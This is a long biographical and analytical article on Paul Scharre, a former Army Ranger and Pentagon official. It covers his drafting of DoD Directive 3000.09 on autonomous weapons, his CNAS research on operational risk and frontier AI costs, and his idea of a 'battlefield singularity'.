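# Paul Scharre: Army Ranger, Pentagon official and analyst of military AI

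## Education and service as an Army Ranger

Paul Scharre is an American defence analyst and former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons and the military uses of artificial intelligence. He is executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national-security think tank in Washington. Earlier, he worked as a civilian in the Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD), the staff that makes policy for the US Department of Defense. There he led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the first US policy on autonomy in weapons. Much of the debate about military AI still uses its definitions. Scharre also bases arguments on what he saw as a soldier, so his service is relevant to how much weight his views deserve.

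Scharre finished a physics degree in 2001, spent most of the years from 2001 to 2008 in the Army, and took a master's degree in 2006. He worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 2008 to 2013, under the Bush and Obama administrations, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes. By the end of that period, he was special assistant to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, according to Just Security's *Paul Scharre*. He joined the Center for a New American Security in 2014.

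### Terms

US policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty to prohibit and regulate such weapons, points out that this definition is almost unchanged from the 2012 policy that the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or kinds of target, that a human operator has selected.

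In a 2018 talk at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, Scharre explained the difference using two weapons that attack radars. A pilot who fires a high-speed anti-radiation missile already knows of a particular enemy radar, and the missile's sensor ensures that it hits. The Israeli Harpy drone can search over hundreds of kilometres and loiter for up to two and a half hours, so whoever launches it need only suspect that there are radars somewhere in the area. He compared the missile to a police dog sent after a fleeing suspect, and contrasted it with a stray that roams the streets and picks its own victims.

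People in this field also describe a human's role by its relation to a "loop" of decisions. A human in the loop must approve each engagement. A human on the loop can watch the weapon and stop it, and a human out of the loop has no part in the engagement once the weapon is active. Just Security explains that each step outwards gives the machine more freedom of action and people less direct control. The same weapon can operate with different levels of human control. The crew of a US Navy ship normally decides when its Phalanx gun fires, but the gun also has an automatic mode for mass missile attacks, in which it shoots at anything that matches set speeds, altitudes and radar signatures.

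DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that this vocabulary suited simple, linear systems but has outlived its usefulness as systems have grown more complex. According to an article in War on the Rocks, "loop" can misleadingly suggest continuous human oversight where there may be none. The terms are still common, and Scharre uses them.

### Physics, public policy and an early book on AI

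Scharre earned his first two degrees at Washington University in St. Louis, which lists his bachelor's in physics under 2001 and his master's in political economy and public policy under 2006. He graduated cum laude in physics, according to an earlier CNAS biography.

Scharre's interest in machine intelligence predates both of his degrees. In the late 1990s he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that computers would exceed human intelligence. Scharre recalled on a Carnegie Council podcast that the idea fascinated him, but that the forecasts, including one that neural networks would come to fruition, "seemed wild-eyed and crazy". They began to look more real to him in the late 2000s, after he had seen robots used in Iraq and as robotic autonomy matured. He then looked for chances to work on the subject.

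The book's influence on Scharre is easy to overstate. He was looking back over some 25 years, after neural networks had succeeded, and someone who works on AI is likely to remember the book that was right about them. He says that reading it left him curious, and that the robots moved him to act on that curiosity.

### Ranger service and its dates

According to his official CNAS biography, Scharre led a special operations reconnaissance team in the 3rd Ranger Battalion and completed multiple tours in Iraq and Afghanistan. The battalion is part of the 75th Ranger Regiment, the Army's special-operations light infantry. He graduated from the Army's Airborne School, which teaches parachuting, and its Sniper School. He also graduated from Ranger School, a demanding course in small-unit leadership, and was honor graduate of the Ranger Indoctrination Program, then the regiment's entry course for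 junior soldiers.

A reconnaissance team leader takes a few soldiers ahead of the main force, or well away from it, to observe unseen and report back. On one mission Scharre has described, his team climbed all night with 120-pound packs, hid behind rocks before dawn and tallied movement on the road below, with a quick reaction force available by radio.

Sources differ on the dates of his service. KCRW's *Paul Scharre*, a radio station's guest page, gives a single period, 2001 to 2008, for his special operations in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Org's *Paul Scharre*, an online organisation chart, lists him as a Ranger reconnaissance team leader from 2001 to 2005 and a civil affairs specialist from 2006 to 2008. Civil affairs soldiers build relationships with civilian communities, help them restore basic infrastructure and make it easier to gather intelligence, according to Notre Dame Magazine's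 *Waging a Wiser War*. But a 2023 TIME profile describes Scharre travelling through Iraq with "his U.S. Army Ranger unit" in 2007, when The Org lists him in civil affairs.

An organisation chart of this kind is weak evidence, and the CNAS biography doesn't mention civil affairs. Still, the split fits the other facts rather well. It allows time for the master's degree of 2006. When Scharre tells the story that TIME retells, he places it in Diyala province during the surge of US troops in 2007–2008 and names no unit. Lightsey's *Civil Affairs Support to the Surge* describes how the newly formed 95th Civil Affairs Brigade went to Iraq in 2007 to support conventional combat brigades. KCRW's wording is also compatible with civil affairs service, since the Army counts civil affairs among its special-operations forces. Perhaps Scharre left the Ranger battalion around 2005 and returned to Iraq in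 civil affairs, and TIME combined the two periods. That is a guess, and the conflict between the sources remains unresolved.

### The robot and the roadside bomb

By 2006 insurgents in Iraq were mounting about 2,500 roadside-bomb attacks a month, according to Brookings. The bombs were the leading cause of casualties among US troops, and a bomb-disposal team typically answered more than 600 calls in one tour.

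Scharre told Roth (2017), in *Robotics revolutionary*, an interview for the magazine *Army AL&T*, that his convoy in Diyala had stopped for one of these bombs and waited for the engineers, who drove up in a large armoured vehicle. He expected a man in a bomb suit to walk over to the device, but a robot rolled out instead. "It was like a light bulb went off," he said. He recalled thinking that the robots should do the dangerous jobs.

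He concluded that distance protects soldiers and took that lesson to the Pentagon, where, TIME reports, one of his first interests was using robotics to put more space between military personnel and threats. In the 2017 interview, he said a swarm of small drones could map a house before soldiers storm it, so that a robot takes the first bullet. He also said unmanned vehicles could carry out the wounded, and complained that the Army's medical community had opposed this in writing three times.

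The case for using robots in bomb disposal hardly depends on Scharre's account. The US military sent more than 6,000 ground robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, largely because of such bombs. But the episode does not support autonomous weapons, because operators controlled the bomb-disposal robots of those years remotely and still made every decision. Scharre himself distinguishes bomb-disposal robots from autonomous weapons. In the same interview he called it "probably not a good idea" to send an armed robot off to find and destroy targets where nobody could communicate with it. The law would not obviously forbid this, he said, but it does not forbid a hand grenade with a half-second fuze either.

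### Two encounters in Afghanistan

In his first book, *Army of None*, Scharre tells the story he has repeated most often. In the spring of 2004 his sniper team was on a mountain near the Pakistani border, watching routes that Taliban fighters might be using to cross back into Afghanistan. The rocks gave poor cover, and at daybreak a farmer spotted the men's heads. Before long a girl of five or six came up from the village with two goats and walked a long, slow loop around the team, glancing at them often. The men heard chirping and thought the girl was whistling to her goats. They realised only later that the sound came from a radio and that she had been reporting their position.

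Soon after she left, Taliban fighters came up a draw in the mountainside that they thought would hide them, but the team saw them first. The gunfight brought the whole village outside, and the crowd below grew too large for the team to hold off, so Scharre radioed for the reaction force to get the team out.

Back at the safe house, the men discussed what they would do in a similar situation. Scharre told his audience at the Carnegie Council that one idea was to stop any civilian who came that close and search for a radio, so that they would know whether they had been given away. Nobody suggested shooting the girl. Shooting her would have been legal, he argues, because the laws of war set no minimum age for combatants and she was taking part in hostilities by spotting for the enemy, but it would also have been plainly wrong. He concludes that a machine programmed to kill lawful combatants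 would have attacked her. His example suggests that a lawful act can still be wrong, and that recognising when it is takes human judgement.

Scharre told a second story to Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast, in an interview recorded in October 2025. He and two others were patrolling a ridge in Afghanistan when they saw a man coming roughly towards them. The man might have had a weapon or a radio under his cloak, or friends nearby. They lost sight of him. Scharre worried that the man would come up behind them, so he worked his way round until he was looking down at the man's back through a crack in the rocks. He could hear the man talking but did not understand the language. The man could have been calling in an attack, and Scharre's unit had already met someone who herded goats as cover for doing so. Scharre settled in with his rifle, ready to fire, and watched for a sign of whether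 the man was a threat.

Then the man began to sing. Scharre relaxed, because someone reporting over the radio would not sing. He concluded that the man was a goat herder enjoying the view, watched a little longer and left. He told Rodriguez that the decision made no difference to the war but mattered a great deal to the man and to Scharre himself. He doubts that a machine would have known how to interpret the singing.

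### How far the stories reach

If Scharre has the law right, the case of the girl with the goats shows that an act can be lawful and still wrong. Whether a machine would have killed her, as he claims, depends on its programming. The machine in his example follows only the laws of war, but soldiers also follow rules of engagement, which can be stricter. A designer could program the machine not to fire on children. The men's complete agreement suggests that such a rule would be easy to write, and Scharre himself called the situation relatively simple. Human judgement matters most in cases that no rule-writer foresaw, and hers is probably not one of them.

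The example also assumes a machine that sees rather well. To kill the girl as a lawful target, a weapon would first have had to identify her as one, on evidence that experienced scouts misheard. The team thought she was scouting them, but they understood about the radio only afterwards. *Book review*, by Drone Wars, a British group critical of armed drones, says the soldiers realised this while she was still circling, which makes the choice look starker than it was on the mountain. In the story of the singing man, by contrast, the worry is that a machine would understand too little.

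That worry concerns the limits of software, so it weakens as software improves. In 2018 Scharre wrote that AI programs identified objects in images without grasping the big picture. Rodriguez suggested to him that today's language models seem to reason about context and stakes, and that developers can train them to be cautious. She was discussing nuclear early warning, but her point also applies to what happened on the ridge. A system that understood Pashto could have told Scharre what the man was saying, which was what he most needed to know. Elsewhere in the interview, Scharre allowed that AI systems may come to understand the consequences of their actions as people do. "Maybe they will," he said, adding that he was "a little bit conservative" on this.

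People misread context too. In August 2021 the crew of an American drone spent a day watching Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a US-based aid organisation, run errands around Kabul, without knowing who he was. As The Intercept (2021) recounts, they mistook harmless acts, such as loading water containers into his car, for signs of a threat, and the strike killed ten people. Scharre's own suspicion on the ridge arose partly because an earlier goat herder had been a spotter. Both of his stories are firsthand accounts that end with the right decision. They are not evidence of how often soldiers get such decisions wrong, and a claim that people judge better than machines would require error rates for both.

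His two lessons also conflict in the Kabul strike. Distance protected the drone crew but left them with only a picture to go on. Scharre was close enough to hear the man singing, which also put him within range of whatever the man might have had under his cloak. Closeness does not necessarily improve judgement, since a more frightened soldier in the same spot might have fired before the song began. People who think autonomous weapons could make war more humane have such cases in mind when they say that machines never tire, get angry or seek revenge.

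## Writing the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, 2008–2013

Autonomous weapons were only part of Scharre's job during his five years in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. According to his CNAS biography, he helped draft policy guidance in the 2010 Quadrennial Defense Review, a review of the department's strategy, and in the 2012 Defense Strategic Guidance, which set military priorities for a time of tighter budgets. He also led efforts to set policy on surveillance programmes and on directed energy, which includes laser weapons. His last post was special assistant to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy.

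So many people contribute to a strategy review that it is hard to identify Scharre's contributions to either document. His role in Directive 3000.09 is easier to identify because the directive is short, covers one subject and came from a working group he led.

### Why the department wanted a policy

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive was meant to define officials' responsibilities for weapons with autonomous functions and to make "unintended engagements", attacks that harm people or objects the operators did not mean to target, less likely and less damaging. Its glossary lists many possible causes of failure, including software errors, breakdowns, human mistakes, jamming, decoys, hacking and unforeseen situations. The main worry was evidently weapons that go wrong or that an enemy takes over. The directive does not discuss whether it is wrong in principle for a machine to decide to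 kill, the question behind Scharre's story of the girl with the goats.

Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called the directive the first policy by any country on fully autonomous weapons, and added that such weapons did not yet exist. The second claim was not quite right by the directive's own definition, because the Israeli Harpy drone already hunted radars without an operator choosing them. But few such weapons existed, and the department was mostly writing rules for weapons it had not yet built.

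Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published a report on the same subject two days before the directive came out. The directive was almost certainly not a reply, because it assigns duties to ten offices or groups of offices, and a large department would need more than two days to agree on such a text.

### The working group and the signature

The directive assigns duties to the department's policy, acquisition and personnel chiefs, its testing director, its lawyers, the armed services, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the commanders who run operations. Scharre could not order any of them to accept a sentence, so leading the working group presumably meant finding wording they would all accept. That may be one reason the directive's best-known phrase is so open to interpretation.

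Scharre led the drafting but could not put the policy into force himself. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, decided to adopt it and signed the directive on November 21, 2012.

### Rules for all the weapons it covers

The definitions depend on who selects the target. A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as an operator has chosen the individual target or the "specific target group". Missiles that lock on to a target only after launch still count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the chosen targets are the only ones in view when the seeker switches on. The same missile could fall into either class, depending on how the crew uses it.

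The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions, unarmed robots or munitions that an operator steers by hand. All other systems must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive never defines "appropriate", but reviewers have to check for human judgement in the planning and use of the weapon, which suggests that it belongs there. A commander who decides to launch a weapon at a certain place and time is exercising this kind of judgement, even if nobody approves the individual shots. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) stresses that an informed decision of this kind requires training and doctrine that explain what the weapon can and cannot do, and controls that a trained operator readily understands.

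The testing rules require engineers to check hardware and software, then try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, and look for unintended behaviour. The weapon must finish an engagement in the time its commander intended, or else break off or ask for further instructions. After any later software change, the 2012 text requires a regression test, which repeats earlier tests to check whether the change has broken a safety feature. Testers must also look for new "operating states", such as an extra search mode, and for new ways of moving between states. Even a small patch could require the whole weapon to repeat operational testing if it created a new way to go from searching to firing.

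### Exemptions and the senior review

In 2012 three classes of weapon could go through the ordinary approval process. The first was semi-autonomous weapons. The second was human-supervised autonomous weapons that defended a crewed base or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for a person to handle, provided the weapons did not select humans as targets. The third was autonomous weapons that used non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of jamming, against equipment.

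Any other weapon needed approval twice from the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before formal development, they examined the design, the plans for testing and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they examined the test results, the training and a completed legal review. The first decision was based largely on what the weapon was expected to do, so the second gave officials a chance to stop one that had fallen short.

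### What the 2023 revision changed

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved a new version of the policy in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon's first director of emerging capabilities policy, led the update and told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense. Twelve days after it took effect, Scharre, who had left the government a decade earlier, went through it for CNAS in *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023). CNAS introduced the piece by describing the new version as the first major policy update since 2012. The two descriptions are compatible because the department rewrote the whole text but changed little of the substance.

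Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart, a set of ethical principles for AI and a standing working group that advises programmes on whether they need senior review. It concluded that these additions made a vague process clear without "imposing any major new limitations". Two of the experts it consulted, Michael Klare and Zachary Kallenborn, thought the revision would make autonomous weapons easier to develop.

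Some of the smaller changes made the policy less strict. The Department of Defense added a fourth exemption, for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against attacking equipment. The 2012 testing rules were meant to "ensure" that weapons work as expected, while the new ones are meant to provide "sufficient confidence" that they do. Other changes are stricter. Weapons now have to stay within limits on area as well as time, and before fielding a weapon the department must show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

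The 2023 text dropped a sentence from the 2012 version that required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not to start choosing their own targets if they lost contact with their operators. A drone built to choose its own targets when someone jams its radio link would still need senior review, because under the 2023 text a weapon loses the exemption for semi-autonomous systems if it has any mode in which its makers intend it to act autonomously.

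### A radar hunter and a ship's gun

If the US military wanted a munition like the Harpy, which dives on whatever radar it finds in the area its operator has picked, the directive would apply because it covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically. People often call such a weapon semi-autonomous because the operator has chosen a kind of target. Under the 2023 glossary it is autonomous, because a target group has to be discrete, such as a particular formation of tanks, and a type of target does not qualify. The 2012 text left "target group" undefined, so a programme manager could at least have argued that the radars of one air-defence network were a specific group.

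None of the exemptions fits either. The munition searches for targets rather than defending a base, a ship or a drone, and it destroys what it hits. Letting the operator watch by video and call off the dive would not exempt it, because the exemption for supervised weapons covers only defensive ones. The munition therefore needs senior review before formal development and again before fielding. If the department bought a finished one abroad, presumably only the second review would apply. The reviewers would have to satisfy themselves that the search ends at a set time and boundary, that the design accounts for the risk to radars that are not targets, such as one at a civilian airport, and that an enemy could not easily lure the munition away with decoys.

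The Phalanx gun on a Navy ship is also an autonomous weapon when it is in automatic mode, even though a sailor can switch it off. But it belongs to the second exempt class because an operator supervises it, it shoots at incoming missiles rather than people, and it protects a crewed ship against attacks that leave no time for deliberation. Such systems are exempt only from the senior review, so the Phalanx still needs testing, a legal review and ordinary approval. *DoD issues new directive on use of autonomous drones* (2013), a trade journal item, wrongly placed the similar Patriot missile system outside the directive altogether on the grounds that people supervise it.

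The directive does not explain why it treats the two weapons so differently, but the reason is probably that the gun fires close to the ship, for a short time, while a crew watches and can stop it. The munition might pick its target two hours after launch, far from anyone who would notice a mistake. Exempt weapons are not necessarily safe, as the Patriot's record of shooting down friendly aircraft shows. The exemption also depends on how a weapon is used. A commander would need specific approval to use an exempt gun in automatic mode against people ashore.

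### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

These rules permit the radar hunter once the right officials have agreed to it, and no human has to approve its attacks. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by CSIS, another Washington think tank, states that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons and that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in department policy.

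The misreading persists even inside the Pentagon. A defence official claimed in a statement for NOTUS's June 2026 article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop". That may be true in the loose sense that some person always decides to use the weapon, but the phrase usually means that a human approves each engagement, which the directive does not require.

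The policy is easy to misread. "Human judgment over the use of force" can sound like a requirement that a person pull the trigger, and the list of weapons exempt from review can look like a list of the only ones permitted. The review itself may have looked like a ban to outsiders, since for years no weapon seemed to have gone through it. A 2019 Congressional Research Service report, cited by Human Rights Watch, found no weapon known to have done so.

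Some early critics made the opposite mistake. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, read the directive as a presumption that the United States would go ahead with autonomous weapons, and pointed to a line saying commanders "shall" use them in accordance with the directive. The line goes on to set conditions about design, testing and training, and reads more naturally as a limit on how commanders use such weapons than as an order to use them. But Gubrud was right that the policy does not rule these weapons out.

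### The critics' case and the replies

Human Rights Watch calls the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of these weapons, and finds its standard of human judgement ambiguous. The standard is ambiguous, but it has to cover both a homing missile and a gun that must fire within seconds, and a requirement to approve each shot would rule out defences that navies have relied on for decades. The review process is a better answer to the charge of vagueness, because it requires officials to check for specific things, such as time limits and working controls. CSIS calls the process "incredibly rigorous", but it does little to address weapons that never go through it.

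A weapon can fairly easily avoid being classed as autonomous, because the classes depend on intended use. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the military fields some weapons that can act autonomously as semi-autonomous ones, by policy alone. Commanders need approval to use such a weapon autonomously, but nothing in the machine prevents them from doing so without it.

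Human Rights Watch also objects to the waiver that lets the Deputy Secretary set aside the senior review in urgent cases. The 2012 text excluded the legal review from any waiver. The 2023 text drops that exclusion, but a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires a legal review of every such weapon. The bigger change is that one reviewing official can now request a waiver alone, because the 2023 text joins the three officials with "or" where the 2012 text used "and".

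Outsiders cannot tell how often the review process is used. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been, or would be, through it. Defenders who praise the review's rigour are therefore asking outsiders to take it on trust. There may be good reasons to keep a weapon secret, but a yearly count of approvals, refusals and waivers would reveal very little.

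The last objection is that the directive is only a policy, which the department can rewrite whenever it likes. Scharre has remarked that no law forbids a hand grenade with a half-second fuze, which suggests that a policy is useful for stopping weapons that are lawful but a terrible idea. That answers people who think the laws of war are enough, but not those who want Congress to make the rules binding. Horowitz partly agrees with the second group. He told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about changes to the directive, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but that it would be useful for Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force.

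### Where the directive stands in late 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster, and it blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable and holds commanders accountable for their use. It came a few months after the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

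Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the department to question the rewrite, asking among other things whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm (Gallego, 2026). Some analysts want an update for their own reasons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should cover the software that fuses sensor data and picks targets, as well as the drone or missile that carries out the strike.

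The deadline was September 3, but it is unconfirmed whether the department met it. The memorandum did not cancel the existing directive, so the 2023 text is still in force unless a new version has replaced it.

Congress may write part of the policy into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would codify the review process, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon record how it selected its targets. It would also create a register of failures and near misses. The bill was apparently still pending in the autumn, when the Center for American Progress urged legislators to include strong safeguards in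 it, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

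## Research and leadership at the Center for a New American Security

Scharre joined CNAS as a fellow in 2014 and later became a senior fellow in its Defense Program. Think tank fellows write reports, brief officials and try to get their ideas into policy. He no longer needed ten Pentagon offices to accept his wording, but he had also lost the power to put rules into directives.

### From fellow to executive vice president

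His first management post was director of the Future of Warfare Initiative, which studied how robotics, autonomy and AI might change combat. In July 2017 he took over the Technology and National Security Program from Ben FitzGerald, who had left to join the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee. *Paul Scharre Named Director of CNAS Technology and National Security Program* (Urwitz, 2017) lists the program's subjects as AI, autonomy, emerging technologies and cyber-physical systems (machines that combine software with physical parts). The announcement named only three other researchers, two of them adjuncts.

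In April 2021 Scharre became vice president and director of studies at CNAS. He was responsible for the research agenda, publications and research staff of the whole organisation (CNAS, 2021). By August, Martijn Rasser was directing the technology programme (CNAS, 2021).

The date of his promotion to executive vice president is less clear. CNAS described him as vice president and director of studies in a May 2023 biography, and as "Executive Vice President and Director of Studies" in a later one. CNAS (2025) announced that Katherine Kuzminski became director of studies in March 2025, with the duties Scharre had received in 2021. His current biography no longer includes that title. He was therefore probably promoted between May 2023 and March 2025.

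CNAS's biographies do not specify what Scharre controls as executive vice president. Kuzminski now manages the research staff, and Vivek Chilukuri directs the technology programme. Scharre still writes his own reports and reads colleagues' drafts, and he is thanked for his comments in a November 2025 CNAS report.

He also testified before the Senate Armed Services Committee in November 2015, at a hearing on the future of warfare, and before a House Armed Services subcommittee in January 2018, at a hearing on China's pursuit of emerging technologies.

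### Who pays for the research

CNAS takes money from defence contractors, technology companies, foundations and governments, including companies that sell the systems its researchers write about. In a 2020 study of the 50 leading American think tanks, the Center for International Policy, a group critical of military spending, ranked CNAS second to RAND in money from the US government and defence contractors. The group counted almost $9 million to CNAS from 2014 to 2019. In a 2021 report on CNAS, the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, accused it of recommending policies that would benefit its donors.

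CNAS replies that it keeps sole editorial control over its work, takes no institutional positions and publishes a list of its donors. Readers can use the list to look for conflicts of interest, but it gives amounts only in broad bands and does not show what donors hoped to get. Editorial control also protects the conclusions more than the choice of subjects, because donors can still fund one project and not another.

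Scharre's record doesn't settle whether funders influenced his work. He has published long warnings about weapons that contractors would like to sell, but he also opposes a general ban on them and wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, which suits the same companies. Some of the money for CNAS's AI work came from a funder with different priorities, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which is concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. The question of influence matters more for the years when Scharre managed the research agenda than for his years as a fellow.

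### Operational risk

Scharre set out his main argument about accidents in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, which CNAS published in February 2016. Operational risk is the chance that a weapon in use fails or behaves in ways its operators did not intend, together with the damage that would follow. He took much of the reasoning from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident that accidents are a normal result of how some systems are built.

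Such systems are complex, so their parts can interact in ways that nobody foresaw, and testers cannot try every combination. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one failure sets off the next, which can lead to an accident before anyone can step in. Better engineering makes accidents rarer, but an extra safety device is another part that can interact with the rest.

Requiring a person to approve each attack makes a weapon system less tightly coupled. If a semi-autonomous weapon selects the wrong target, the operator can notice after one shot and stop. An autonomous weapon may keep attacking until someone regains control or it runs out of ammunition. Scharre therefore measures the danger by the damage a weapon could do before a person can correct it, so two weapons that fail equally often can carry very different risks.

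Deploying many copies of a weapon makes the problem worse, because they all share the same flaws. If 100 human operators each have an independent one per cent chance of misjudging a situation, on average one of them will get it wrong, and it is almost impossible that all of them will. If 100 identical weapons share a flaw that appears in one per cent of situations, the average number of errors is still one, but in those situations all 100 weapons make the same mistake at once. Scharre warned that such a failure could lead to mass fratricide, with large numbers of weapons attacking their own side. An enemy who found the flaw could also trigger it on purpose.

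The contrast is less sharp in practice. People with the same training and the same faulty briefing also make the same mistakes, and engineers who find a software flaw can correct it in every copy. In a war, though, they may find it only after the weapons have fired.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Scharre uses the US Army's Patriot air-defence system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a case study. On March 23 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and the electronic identification that should have marked it as friendly did not work. On April 2 another battery responded to a ballistic missile that appeared on its screens but did not exist, and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

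Scharre discussed the shootdowns again in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). He wrote that humans were "in the loop" both times, but automation was part of the reason they didn't understand how the system worked. He considers the loss of trust that followed even more damaging than the deaths. After the second shootdown, the military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion.

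The case supports his claim about complex systems better than it supports human approval as a remedy. The crews relied on the Patriot to identify aircraft, so their approval added little protection. A Defense Science Board task force on the system's performance found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Human approval is a safeguard only if operators have the time, the training and some independent information to disagree with the machine. But people did notice the pattern and stopped using the weapon after it had shot down two aircraft. Scharre fears that with large numbers of autonomous weapons, this kind of correction would come too late.

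Some organisations run dangerous, complex systems for decades with few accidents. The usual examples, aircraft carriers and the US Navy's nuclear submarines, are the best evidence against Perrow's pessimism. Scharre accepts these examples but points out that they rely on experienced people who practise constantly and adapt when something odd happens. Without those people, the systems lose much of what made them safe. An enemy in wartime also creates conditions that no peacetime routine has covered.

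In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre denied that an AI arms race was under way, but warned that countries that believe there is one may cut testing short and field unsafe systems.

### The doctorate

Scharre's doctoral thesis in war studies at King's College London, *Autonomous Weapons and Stability* (2020), centers on the possibility of an accident with an autonomous weapon while two nuclear powers are trying to avoid a war, when the consequences would be worse. He surveyed dozens of military and cyber systems and concluded that wide use of fully autonomous weapons would be new in war. He then asked how they would affect stability, by which he meant the ability of governments to keep a crisis from becoming a war, to limit a war once it starts and to end it.

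Scharre argues that autonomous weapons could help, because a machine follows its instructions and will not start shooting out of fear or anger. Leaders would have more direct control over what happens at the front. But following instructions exactly is dangerous when they do not fit the situation, and the other side could mistake an accidental attack for a deliberate one. In the thesis, he uses accidents in other complex systems to argue that militaries should expect such failures.

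### The falling cost of frontier AI

In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, published in March 2024, Scharre turned from weapons to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. He estimated that by the late 2020s or early 2030s, developers could be training these models with about 1,000 times the compute, or processing power, that OpenAI had used for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. With better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips, the effective increase would be about a million times. He thought large technology companies could afford this without government money or a breakthrough in chip design.

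As the largest models become more expensive, only a few companies would remain at the frontier, making it easier for regulators to watch them. But the cost of matching any past model falls quickly. Suppose chips double in performance per dollar every two years and better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight or nine months, both common estimates at the time. After four years, chips would deliver four times the performance per dollar and algorithms would need about a fiftieth of the compute, so a model that originally cost $100 million to train would cost about $500,000.

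Hundreds of organisations may therefore be able to afford a dangerous capability a few years after only three companies could. Rules that apply only above a fixed amount of training compute would not cover the later, cheaper models. Export controls on advanced chips slow the fall in cost for those who cannot buy the chips, but they do not address improvements in algorithms, which account for most of the fall in this example. Scharre concluded that hardware controls could delay the spread of such capabilities, and that governments needed to use the extra time.

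The projection of compute held up well at first. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used roughly 25 times GPT-4's compute to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. At that pace, training compute would reach 1,000 times GPT-4's in about 2028, near the early end of Scharre's range. However, training compute has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. Since late 2024, developers have greatly improved models by letting them reason for longer before they answer, which uses compute after training. They can also train a small model on a stronger one's outputs, at a fraction of what the stronger model cost to train. Both developments strengthen his argument that capabilities spread, and they make a threshold based on training compute less useful than it looked in 2024.

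### The battlefield singularity

Scharre's best-known forecast is that machine-driven combat could become too fast for people to follow and direct, a point he calls the "battlefield singularity", borrowing the term from Chinese scholars. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours in December 2025, he described how this could grow out of existing practice. Automatic missile defences like those on Navy ships have existed since at least the 1980s. He expects machine control to spread from such narrow uses over several decades until it covers a whole front, with thousands of drones on each side responding to one another. Commanders would be like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general plan but not to intervene in the play.

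He argues that the biggest change would be in command. Armies have squads, platoons and battalions because nobody can give orders to 10,000 soldiers individually. Drones that share information could coordinate without that hierarchy, attack from several directions at once and repair gaps in their communications network. He asked listeners to imagine a football match with 100 players on each side and 50 balls.

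Robert Work, who ran CNAS before becoming deputy defence secretary, asked what the United States would do if its rivals handed decisions to machines that were faster but chose badly. Scharre thinks each side could feel forced to match the other's speed. Even if no general wanted it, the result might be what he calls a flash war, after the sudden crashes that automated trading has caused on stock markets. Exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices swing too far, but he sees no good way to pause a war. He has explained the need for military circuit breakers more clearly than how to build them. According to Rodriguez, he nevertheless considers them vital and a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic.

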